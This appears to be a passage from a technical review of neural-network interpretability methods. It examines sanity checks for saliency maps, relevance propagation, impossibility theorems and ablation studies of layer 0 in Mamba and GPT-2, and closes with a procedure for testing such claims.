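Ye's experiment checked gradient scores for a model's own components. Researchers have more often tested maps over words or pixels, and several popular methods have failed. A failure caused by a flaw in the derivatives also matters for layer profiles, but one caused by the shape of a handwritten digit may not.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if someone erases what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps for image classifiers meet this standard in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the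 networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which weights the last convolutional layer's feature maps by their gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, gave almost the same map however many layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that every method it tested that leaves the backward pass unmodified responds to randomised weights.

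In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird was still recognisable after several blocks had been given random weights, but the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost immediately. The bird stays recognisable because both methods multiply gradients by the input. For handwritten digits on a background of zeros, this product is zero everywhere in the background, so the digit's outline appears whatever the model has learned.

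Layer profiles that use gradient times activation have the same weakness. If the gradients were random vectors of equal length, the typical size of the score would be proportional to the length of the activation. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream becomes roughly 11 times longer at layer 0, so the score for the whole stream would also rise roughly 11-fold, even if the gradients were meaningless.

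Some saliency maps also depend on which pixel value is represented as zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that make identical predictions, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Plain gradients were the same for both networks, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline differed. Integrated gradients matched when the baseline was a black image.

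Something similar can happen inside a transformer. In the Pythia models, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, moving a constant vector $c$ from the MLP's output bias to the attention's leaves the model's computation unchanged. But it moves $g\cdot c$ of gradient times activation from the MLP to attention, where $g$ is the gradient at the block's output. It would also change the results of zero ablation, but not those of mean ablation. The block's total gradient times activation stays the same, so this example affects comparisons within a layer but not between layers.

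#### Does the task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome depends on the task. An image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, contains only a digit, so an untrained network may respond to the digit just as a trained one should. The two maps could then agree even if the saliency method were perfect.

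Researchers designed tasks where they knew which part of the image a saliency map should highlight. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and the maps differed from those of untrained networks, so guided backpropagation passed. The evidence is mostly example maps compared by eye, but it is easy to see when a map shifts from the digit to the rectangle as the task changes.

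Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they worry that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. A score that added up all the weights would also change when the weights did, without explaining anything.

The objection also applies to layer profiles. Even if an untrained copy has the same peak at layer 0, that doesn't show that layer 0 is unimportant in the trained model. A stronger test would use models in which the experimenter knows where the learning happened. For example, the experimenter could train only layer 3 in one copy of a model and only layer 9 in another, then check whether each copy's profile changes at the layer that was trained.

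#### A revised test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, drew together three criticisms of the original procedure:

- Rescaling maps by their smallest and largest values makes comparisons between methods unreliable, and taking absolute values discards the sign.
- Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact, and skip connections carry their features past the randomised layers.
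- Noisy maps differ from each other whatever the model does, so the test favours noisy methods such as plain gradients.

Their first revision averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the input and randomises from the bottom up. Removing noise made plain gradients look worse, as expected. The largest gap between methods in structural similarity fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another. Roughly nine tenths of the gap remained, so noise seems to explain only a small part of it.

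Their second revision measures how much more complex a map becomes when all the weights are random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values, $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map from the random model. No method did best on all the datasets and networks tested. The score can miss changes in where the values are, because a histogram doesn't record their locations. If three pixels change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the most important pixel is different but $q$ is zero.

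That makes the second revision unsuitable for layer profiles. Moving a peak from layer 0 to layer 31 would leave $q$ unchanged. The criticism about the order of randomisation is directly relevant to transformers because their residual stream is a set of skip connections running through the whole model. Rank correlations between profiles are also noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.30 for unrelated profiles of a 12-layer model.

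### Hiding a password in a long text

A different kind of test gives a language model a task where the relevant words are known in advance. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long irrelevant text and asked LLaMA-2-7B for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they measured the hit ratio, the share of saliency that falls on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question.

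The results cover seven methods, including gradient norms, gradient times input and attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers. All seven gave substantial weight to the irrelevant text, and their hit ratios dropped steeply once the input exceeded about 1,000 tokens. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods scored close to a baseline that gives every token the same weight. Zhang and colleagues report that more than 90% of the weight is misplaced in prompts of 10,000 tokens. Much of the misplaced weight went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

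Some of that decline comes simply from adding irrelevant tokens. Suppose a prompt has 100 relevant tokens and a method gives each of them ten times as much weight as each irrelevant token. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens, the hit ratio is 50%. With 10,000, it is 9%, even though the method still ranks every relevant token above every irrelevant one. The 90% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Methods that score close to the uniform baseline have a more serious problem, since a constant tenfold weighting would keep them well above it.

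The hit ratio can also be too high because it counts the whole system prompt, which comes first, as relevant. Attention sinks concentrate gradients at the start of the text, so a method could score well for weight that has nothing to do with the password. Zhang and colleagues' ground truth also depends on the assumption that the irrelevant text has no causal influence. This is open to some doubt, since punctuation can affect how attention is distributed even if its meaning doesn't matter. Deleting or replacing parts of the text and measuring the probability of the answer would test this assumption.

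Their own proposal learns a small bias for each token's attention scores that makes the target answer more likely, and treats large biases as signs of importance. The idea came from prompts with contradictory passwords, where increasing attention to the second password raised the probability of that answer from about 14% to 40%. They report accuracy 10–30% higher than existing methods, though on a test they designed. The bias measures how much a token could influence the answer if it received more attention, which may differ from its influence in the original run.

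If 90% of the saliency at the embeddings is on irrelevant text, a layer profile that sums over all positions includes that 90% in the layer's total. The experiment didn't measure saliency in higher layers, where positions after the password can carry information about it. Removing the misplaced saliency would change the ranking of layers only if its share differed from layer to layer. Calculating the profile with and without the positions of the irrelevant text would show whether they affect the ranking.

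### Relevance propagation and leaving words out

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the model's output score among the parts of each layer in turn, moving backwards to the input and keeping the total the same at every step. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared LRP with the direct approach of removing one word at a time and measuring the change in output.

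The simplest example is the product $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. One version of LRP splits the credit for a product equally between the two numbers being multiplied. If the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, they are 12, 6 and 6. The scores depend on the order of multiplication even though the function is the same.

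Leaving out any one of the three inputs changes the output by 24. Gradient times input also gives each input a score of 24, while integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives each a score of 8. Integrated gradients isn't wrong here, because it is a complete method and its scores must add up to 24.

You et al. then tested BERT, an encoder model, on short film reviews (SST) and long ones (IMDB). AttnLRP divides credit between attention weights and the values they multiply, and passes some of it back through the softmax. CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants and sends all credit to the values. The "removal gap" is the difference between the model's output when the least important words are removed first and its output when the most important words are removed first, and a larger gap is better.

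| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

Integrated gradients did badly on both measures, but which kind of LRP did better depended on the measure. CP-LRP was much closer to leave-one-out on SST, while AttnLRP had the larger removal gap.

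On IMDB, leave-one-out had less than half the removal gap of either kind of LRP. A likely reason is repetition. If a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", removing one may barely change the prediction, so leave-one-out gives both a low score even though removing both would matter. Ablation has the same problem with components that can compensate for each other. A measure that correlates poorly with leave-one-out is therefore not necessarily wrong. You et al. also note that masking words may give the model unfamiliar inputs.

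When CP-LRP's rule was used in one of BERT's 12 layers at a time to trace the softmax error, agreement with leave-one-out on SST improved most around layers 6 and 10. Errors in later layers also affect how scores are distributed within earlier ones, because LRP works backwards and an early layer receives credit that later layers have already divided. LRP has a more basic limitation for layer profiles because it preserves the total and so gives every full layer the same score, as conductance does.

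### Preferences for certain words and positions

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for biases that an explanation method shows regardless of the text. They generated 20-token sequences, such as random strings of commas and full stops, and labelled them at random. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on sets of 8,000 sequences, repeating the training with ten random seeds. Neither word nor position could help predict the labels, and the models performed at about chance.

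For each of six methods, the researchers recorded the position of the highest-scoring token in every test sequence. They then measured how far the distribution of these positions was from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain gradients had the strongest position bias in BERT, at 0.39, 0.53 and 0.44 on the three artificial datasets, compared with six-method averages of 0.21, 0.31 and 0.30. In ModernBERT, the distance ranged from 0.05 on sequences of unique punctuation marks to 0.66 on commas and full stops, where plain gradients strongly favoured the first token. BERT generally had more position bias than ModernBERT and less bias towards particular tokens.

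A biased saliency map can still be faithful. A model that has learned nothing useful can still respond more strongly to the first token, and an accurate map would show this. Kamp and colleagues point out that the methods disagree about the same trained model, so the model can't be the only source of bias. But the methods also measure different things, and their disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. Changing the first token and measuring how much the output changes would help distinguish bias in the model from bias in the methods.

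Position bias can affect a layer profile that sums over positions, as gradient sinks do. Layers could also be biased, and a similar experiment could detect this. If models trained on random labels have a gradient peak at the same layer for every seed, the peak comes from the architecture, the pretraining or the score, because random labels give the models no useful rule to learn.

### How faithfulness scores can mislead

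Two common scores for word-level explanations are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If $p(x)$ is the probability of the chosen label for text $x$, and $r$ contains only the words that the explanation ranks highest, then

$$\mathrm{suff} = p(x) - p(r), \qquad \mathrm{comp} = p(x) - p(x\setminus r)$$

A good explanation should have low sufficiency, because the important words alone support the prediction, and high comprehensiveness, because the prediction gets worse without them. The formulas in Kamp and colleagues match these definitions, but their prose swaps the descriptions of the two removals. Computing either score means giving the model incomplete text, which may itself disrupt the prediction.

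Soft perturbation keeps part of each word's vector, according to the word's importance score, rather than removing whole words. In 2026, Huang and Chan showed that the test can reward methods for keeping more of the text. Suppose method A gives a score of 1 to two words in a ten-word review and 0 to the rest, while method B gives 0.7 to all ten. B keeps more than three times as much of the text, so the model's prediction will probably change less, even though B doesn't distinguish between the words.

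Comparing each method with a random reordering of its own scores would remove this advantage, because reordering leaves the total unchanged. B would then do exactly as well as its random version. ICE, also from 2026, adds statistical baselines to the evaluation of explanations. Without a baseline, a high score could reflect either a good ranking or an easy test.

This problem could be worse for layers. Skipping layer 0 ruins many language models, so a test that removes the highest-ranked layers first would favour any saliency profile that peaks at layer 0, even if the architecture causes the peak. A random ranking would also do well if it put layer 0 first. A fairer test would keep layer 0 in place and check whether the score ranks the remaining layers correctly.

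### Adding the same amount to every logit

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out what this means for gradients. Let $f_i$ be the logit of class $i$, and add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The loss for class $i$ becomes

$$-\big(f_i + g\big) + \log\sum_j e^{f_j+g} \;=\; -f_i + \log\sum_j e^{f_j}$$

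The two copies of $g$ cancel, so the predictions, the loss and its gradient are unchanged. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g$, which can be anything, so two models with identical predictions can have completely different logit saliency maps.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect on VGG19, an image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image regardless of the class, while heatmaps based on probabilities stayed the same.

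Deliberate tampering is a worst case, and explaining logits often works well in ordinary models. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that explaining logits located the relevant pixels better than explaining probabilities. This held for both gradient-based and integration-based methods, although results for the gradient-based methods fluctuated considerably.

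Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients make sense in ordinary models because the logits also act as an implicit model of what images in each class look like. They trained a network to improve that implicit model, which lowered the network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.0% to 72.2%. Its gradients became better at identifying unimportant pixels, and they explained the ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. A clear map may therefore partly reflect the structure of the images rather than only how the classifier chooses between classes. They advise avoiding logit gradients for interpretability where possible.

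Saliency over layers has the same problem. In a language model, adding one vector $v$ to every token's unembedding vector shifts all the logits by the same amount, so the predictions don't change. But the gradient of a single logit with respect to the normalised final vector changes by $v$, and backpropagation carries this change through every layer.

A toy model without normalisation has the final vector $(a, b)$, where layer 0 writes only $b$ and layer 1 writes only $a$. The logits are $a$ for "France" and $-a$ for "Italy", so layer 0 has no effect on the answer. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, adding $10b$ to both logits raises gradient times activation for the "France" logit from 0 to 10 at layer 0 and leaves it at 1 at layer 1. Layer 0 then appears to dominate, although it still has no effect on the probabilities.

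Zero ablation would not reveal the mistake if the experimenter measured only the "France" logit, which would fall by 10. The difference between the two logits is $2a$ before and after the change, so measuring it gives the correct result with either gradients or ablation. The shift also leaves log-probability and loss unchanged.

The gradient of the loss has a different weakness, in that it can change greatly while the loss barely changes. For example, adding a ripple $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$ but its slope by up to $m\epsilon$, which is 10 when $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$. A ripple like this could also distort layer gradients, but it would barely affect ablation results. Srinivas and Fleuret add that the loss and its gradient are both close to zero on confident predictions, so a little noise can dominate the map.

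### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some methods can be no better than guessing at predicting what happens when an input feature changes. Suppose a user wants to know how a model behaves as feature $j$ varies by up to $\delta$ around its current value, with the other features fixed. The main theorem has four conditions:

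1. The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution.
2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
3. The feature can take values in an interval that extends beyond the neighbourhood, and the baseline has some probability in the part of that interval outside the neighbourhood.
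4. The class of possible models is rich enough. For each behaviour the user wants to distinguish, it contains every model that follows that behaviour in the neighbourhood, whatever the other features are, and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, meet the first two conditions. Under all four, any test that uses only the attribution to tell two behaviours apart satisfies

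$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the worst-case chance of recognising a model with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising one with the second. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives ½ for each, which already reaches this limit.

Two models with a single input feature show why. Let the feature's baseline be 0 and its current value 1. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second also outputs 0 at the baseline, but it rises to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$ and then falls with a slope of −1, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. By completeness, the feature gets an attribution of 1 in both models, but a small increase from its current value raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

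The theorem is about the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't prove that these methods fail on every trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten on each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing both at predicting whether to increase or decrease a feature and at identifying features that barely affect the output. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

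They also prove that plain gradients can perfectly detect whether an output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. The printed statement needs correcting because it uses one neighbourhood for the whole class of models. For any fixed neighbourhood, the functions 0 and $M(z-x)^2$ both have zero gradient at $x$, but the second can change by any amount within the neighbourhood if $M$ is large enough. The result holds if the size of the neighbourhood can depend on the model, or if one limit on curvature applies to all the models.

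Other impossibility results rely on correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that when one group of features is correlated, scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions, and it offers a positive result for scoring features in groups. It describes the earlier theorem as one about models with many linear pieces, but that theorem needs only two pieces outside the neighbourhood. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its proof requires the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can disagree about which features matter. Scoring groups makes sense for transformer components too, since Ye's overrated heads mattered much more together than separately.

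Bilodeau's theorem applies most directly to the units within one layer, if one treats their activations as the inputs to the rest of the network. Applying it to a ranking of layers is harder, because changing layer 0 also changes the activations of every later layer. One could multiply each block's output by a scaling factor set to 1 and treat these factors as the features, with all of them at 0 as the baseline. Integrated gradients would then divide the model's output among the blocks, and a block's share might not show whether slightly increasing its factor would raise or lower the output. But the fourth condition would require that a transformer's output can vary in almost any pattern as the factors change, and the theorem doesn't establish that it can.

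Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the usual layer-zero profile, because gradient norms aren't complete. It also doesn't cover removing a block by turning its dial to the baseline, because the baseline is outside the neighbourhood where the theorem applies.

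## Two claims about layer 0 checked by several methods

Two studies tested claims about layer 0 with more than one method. In a 2024 study of Mamba, a recurrent language model, two kinds of ablation suggested that layer 0 was essential to a name-completion task, but a later test showed that the task rarely depends on layer 0 moving information between words. A 2025 preprint makes the narrower claim that three attention heads in layer 0 of GPT-2 Medium suppress factual answers. Its controls are useful, but the same results could occur if these heads make the model less confident about everything.

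### Layer 0 in a recurrent model

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, asked whether methods developed for transformers also work on Mamba, which has a residual stream but no attention. Each Mamba layer passes information between tokens in two ways. A convolution mixes each token's vector with those just before it, and a running state carries information further along the text. For one channel of the layer,

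$$h_t = \bar A_t \odot h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\cdot h_t + D\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ comes from the convolution, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. $\bar A_t$ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, $\bar B_t$ sets what it writes to the state, and $C_t$ sets what it reads out. A gate then multiplies $y_t$ by a value computed from the layer's input at the same position.

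The model has 370 million parameters and 48 layers. The embedding has its own label, so layer 0 is the first block. Each prompt names three friends who went somewhere, then has two of them give an object to someone, and the right answer is the third friend. The model answers about 96% of the prompts correctly.

The first test was resample ablation. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso changed one name in the prompt, then gave a single layer, at a single position, the input it would have received from the changed prompt. The rest of the stream stayed as it was. They scored the result by

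$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{changed}}}{|d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{changed}}|}$$

where $d$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the changed prompt's answer. The score is 1 if the model behaves as it does on the clean prompt and 0 if it behaves as it does on the changed one. It moved most when they patched layer 0 or layer 39.

Next, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso zeroed each layer's output. The intact model gave the right name 83% of the probability shared among four candidate names. Layers 0 and 39 were again essential, and most of the others mattered much less. The researchers could delete about half of the layers with little loss of accuracy by repeatedly choosing the layer whose removal did the least harm.

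Both results are weak evidence that layer 0 has a special role in this task. Layer 0 receives only the embeddings, so the resample patch amounts to showing it a different name. Deleting the first block ruins many language models regardless of the task.

#### Which layers need to pass information between tokens

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso blocked a layer from passing along anything specific to the prompt by feeding its convolution the changed prompt at every position. The running state comes after the convolution, so it also received only the changed prompt. They started with all 48 layers blocked, then unblocked them one at a time, each time choosing the layer that raised accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They ran the search separately for each combination of sentence template and name change.

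Layers 15 and 39 appeared in every resulting set, and layer 39 was always chosen first. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets. This narrowed the claim that the model needs layer 0 for this task, since the model usually doesn't need that layer to move information between tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso infer that layer 0 mostly processes each token separately.

That inference is probably right, but the patch blocks more than exchange between tokens. The convolution also reads the current token, so a blocked layer loses its normal route for processing that token in place, and only the gate still receives the real prompt. But the two prompts share most of their words, so a blocked layer 0 still processes those words almost as usual. The result fits the idea that layer 0 does general processing that both prompts need. The much larger effect in the first test may come from the gate, which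 that test also corrupted, or from the score, because a logit difference can shrink a lot before the answer becomes wrong.

The search also finds sets of layers that are enough for 90% accuracy. A layer outside a set may still pass useful information in normal operation and be left out only because other layers can make up for its loss.

A gradient method gave similar results. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, scored each connection separately at each token position, and kept the smallest set of connections that gave 85% accuracy. In this set, layer 0's connections were all at the five name positions and led to most of the layers up to layer 40. If layer 0 had been moving names to later positions, one would expect connections at the following words too. But a connection's presence in the set is weak evidence of its strength. The set also included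 connections from layer 39 at positions other than the last, and removing them lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

#### How the claim about layer 39 became more specific

Patching parts of layer 39's convolution separately showed that the layer shifts each name one position forward before writing it to the state. Patching the layer's output had an effect only at the final position, where the model produces its answer.

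In another experiment, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the vectors that layer 39's state receives for each name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's switched the answer to the added name more than 95% of the time. This is more informative than swapping a name at layer 0 because it shows how the name is represented at layer 39. Vectors for the first three names were interchangeable between positions, but they were much less compatible with vectors for the repeated names in the second sentence. Layer 39's convolution can't distinguish a first mention from a repeat, so the difference must come from an earlier layer, and layer 15 is an obvious candidate.

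No similar account exists for layer 0. Every name in these prompts was a single token, so the experiments couldn't test whether layer 0 helps with detokenisation. They also didn't include an unrelated task for comparison, which would show whether layer 0 does anything special for names.

### Three heads in GPT-2 Medium

*Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability* (2025) is a preprint by an independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed. According to the preprint, heads 2, 4 and 7 in layer 0 of GPT-2 Medium (written 0:2, 0:4 and 0:7) make the model hedge when it should give a factual answer.

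The first version describes zeroing the three heads on four sets of prompts with one-token answers, covering facts, negation, counterfactual statements and logic. The logit difference in favour of the right answer rose by 0.40 to 0.85, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the alternative by about 1.5 to 2.3. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.122 to 0.091.

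The preprint compares the three heads with random heads from layer 0, and their effect lies beyond the 99th percentile. This is a better control than random heads from the whole model, which would have been easier to beat because layer 0 is unusual in many ways. The strength of the percentile result depends on how the three heads were found. Layer 0 has 16 heads, which form 560 possible groups of three. If the three heads were chosen for having the largest effect of any group, they would automatically exceed the 99th percentile when compared with the other groups on the same prompts. Testing them on new prompts would remove this problem.

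#### Suppressing facts or lowering confidence

The preprint also reports that the three heads flatten the model's predictions. Without them, entropy falls by 2.4 to 3.8 nats, as if the model were choosing among 11 to 45 times fewer tokens. A change that large could explain the other results even if the heads don't treat facts specially. For example, if the right answer leads by 1.5 logits and removing the heads multiplies every logit by 1.4, the lead grows to 2.1. That rise of 0.6 is within the reported range. Rescaling the logits is also a standard way to improve calibration.

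One could test this by rescaling the intact model's logits until its entropy matches that of the ablated model. If the right answer's lead then grows as much as it does under ablation, the heads control confidence in general. Prompts on which the model prefers the wrong answer would be especially useful, because rescaling increases the wrong answer's lead, while removing a suppressor of facts should reduce it. Measuring the loss on ordinary text without the three heads would also help. The heads presumably do something useful, since training would probably have weakened them if they raised the loss everywhere.

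#### The route to layer 11

The preprint traces about 67% of head 0:2's effect to a route from layer 0 to the residual stream at layer 11. It uses path patching, which changes a component's output along one chosen route only. This supports the claim that the effect passes through the middle of the network, but does not by itself show that layer 11 is special. Patching the whole stream at all positions would carry 100% of the effect at any depth, so the 67% must come from a more limited patch. The result singles out layer 11 only if the same patch carries clearly less of the effect at neighbouring layers.

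The preprint also changes the heads' output along a single direction, which smoothly shifts both the logit difference and the calibration error without harming the other prompt sets. This is its best evidence of a specific effect. But an intervention can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) illustrates this with a three-coordinate example based on work by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose the output is $b + c$, and the activation $(a, b, c)$ is $(1, 0, 1)$ for true statements and $(-1, 0, -1)$ for false ones. Copying the component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ from a true statement into a false one gives $(0, 1, -1)$. The output rises from −1 to 0, although $a$ never affects it and $b$ is normally zero.

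Calling the heads "suppressors" therefore claims more than the ablation results show. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues more generally that a component can matter to a behaviour, and its ablation can be reversible, without justifying a claim about what the component means. The link to hallucination is weaker still. The preprint draws on a theorem by Kalai and colleagues about why language models hallucinate, but that theorem concerns prediction under uncertainty and doesn't imply that hedging should happen in layer 0.

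#### Replications and gradients

No independent replication seems to have appeared. An earlier version of the preprint used Mac hardware and listed a rerun on Nvidia's CUDA platform as future work. The latest version reports that rerun for GPT-2, which makes a hardware quirk unlikely, but the same researcher did both runs. The preprint also reports a pair of suppressor heads, 0:22 and 0:23, in Mistral-7B, with another head that opposes them on logic prompts. Finding a pair that raises the logit difference in a second model is less surprising if many pairs were searched, so this result also needs to be tested on new prompts.

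The abstract describes ablation, path patching and steering but no gradient analysis, so the case doesn't show whether gradient saliency would have found these heads.

### Popular experts and important experts

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a related shortcut in mixture-of-experts models. These models replace the MLP with many smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. People often shrink these models by removing the experts that the router picks least or that have the smallest activations. Engmann and colleagues tested whether such statistics predict the damage from removing an expert.

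The researchers tested four statistics at five layers in each of three models, OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For each of the 60 combinations, they took 200 token positions and recorded how the loss changed when they removed the active expert with the highest value of the statistic, and then when they removed the one with the lowest. If a statistic were useful, removing the highest-valued expert would consistently lead to a larger loss. No statistic met their criterion for this, and the differences were always smaller than 0.23 standard deviations.

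To check that the method could find a real effect, they ranked experts by how much weight the router gave them at that same token. They count one result as significant, an effect of 0.231 in OLMoE's last layer. The check is less convincing than they suggest. Their rule requires two statistical tests to agree, but the second test gave $p = 0.019$ for this result, which misses the corrected threshold of 0.01. They dismiss an almost equal effect of 0.222 in Qwen because the second test gave $p = 0.036$, so either both results should count or neither should. With 200 positions and the strict threshold for the four statistics, the method would detect a true effect of 0.2 only about 40% of the time. The audit is good evidence against large effects but can't exclude small ones.

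Engmann and colleagues also found little damage at layer 0. Removing seven of the eight active experts in OLMoE's layer 0 raised the loss by only 0.028 nats on average, compared with 0.431 nats in the last layer. Removing the whole first block from other models caused severe collapse, but the effect of an ablation depends on how many positions are changed as well as which component is removed. Engmann and colleagues removed experts at one position and measured the prediction there, so attention and the rest of the text were unaffected.

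The comparison with gradients is imperfect, because a gradient does describe an intervention, though a very small one. But a layer profile averaged over many texts shares a weakness with these statistics, because a layer that matters on average may not matter for the prediction someone wants to explain.

### A procedure for testing a claim about layer 0

The following checks start with the ones that need the least computation. For a claim that only concerns sensitivity, the first three are enough.

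1. Name the behaviour and the score. "Layer 0 drives factual recall" is too vague to test. "The first block raises the logit of 'France' relative to 'Italy' after 'Paris is in'" can fail. The claim should also specify the token positions and whether "layer 0" includes the embedding.

2. Compute the same profile in an untrained copy, using several random seeds.

3. Report gradient times activation as well as the gradient norm, and apply it to what the block adds rather than to the whole stream. Repeat both without the first token.

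4. Ablate with two replacement values, such as the component's average output and its output on a different prompt.

5. Ablate components together as well as singly, and measure the logit lead rather than accuracy alone.

6. Compare the result with other layers and with random components of the same type. In Qwen3-1.7B, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) found that 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the effect of a cue on the model's answer. That was 2.85 times as much as random components matched by layer and type, so the random ones still recovered about a third of the effect.

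7. Measure an unrelated task. This is the main test of specificity, and the one that a whole-layer deletion at layer 0 is most likely to fail.

8. Test on prompts that played no part in choosing the component, with the threshold for success fixed beforehand.

Random components don't always give a low baseline, and the baseline varies between models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) restored the original outputs of five late heads after a negation had changed the model's answer. This closed 21.4% of the gap, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets matched by layer. In Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%, so the selected heads closed about 2.5 times as much of the gap as random heads, compared with about 10 times as much in the first model.

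A control group with the same number of heads per layer must overlap with the chosen group if that group contains more than half of the heads in any layer. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* had this problem in Pythia-2.8B, where it examined a group with 443 of the model's 1,024 heads and more than half of the heads in 17 layers. For the three GPT-2 Medium heads, separate controls are available because the other 13 heads in layer 0 form 286 groups of three.

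Checks on specificity and on new prompts can also give different results. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, removing five GPT-2 Small heads clearly damaged copying on new examples more than removing random heads did. The damage to copying was 0.412 nats, only 0.139 nats more than the damage to a control task, and that difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.078$). In a planned rerun with 500 examples, the difference from the control task shrank to 0.056 nats, while the difference from random heads remained. Copying clearly depends on these heads, but the evidence that they are specific to copying is weak.

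Fixing the threshold in advance prevents a researcher from finding reasons afterwards to accept a borderline result. *What Would Falsify It?* required an effect to be at least twice its standard deviation and at least twice the effect of matched random components. An earlier analysis of how the cue affects the model's explanation of its answer had looked promising, with an effect 2.42 times that of random components. On a separate subset, the effect met neither requirement, at 1.85 times that of random components and only 0.57 standard deviations.

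### Combining gradient and ablation results

In the table, a "high" gradient norm is one that stands out from the norms of other layers and of the untrained copy. A "high" ablation effect is one larger than the effect of ablating matched random components.

| Gradient norm | Ablation effect | What one can conclude | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The output is sensitive to this component, and the model needs it for the behaviour | Whether unrelated tasks suffer as much |
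| High | Low | Small changes here affect the output, but the model can manage without the component | Joint ablation, in case other components compensate |
| Low | High | The model needs the component, although small changes to it matter little | A second replacement value, and gradients at several points between the normal and replaced activations |
| Low | Low | Neither method gives evidence that the component matters | Joint ablation, if a backup role is plausible |

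None of the four rows establishes that the model computes the behaviour in that component. Even a component with two high scores may only be doing general processing that every task depends on, which is the most likely explanation for layer 0 in the Mamba study.

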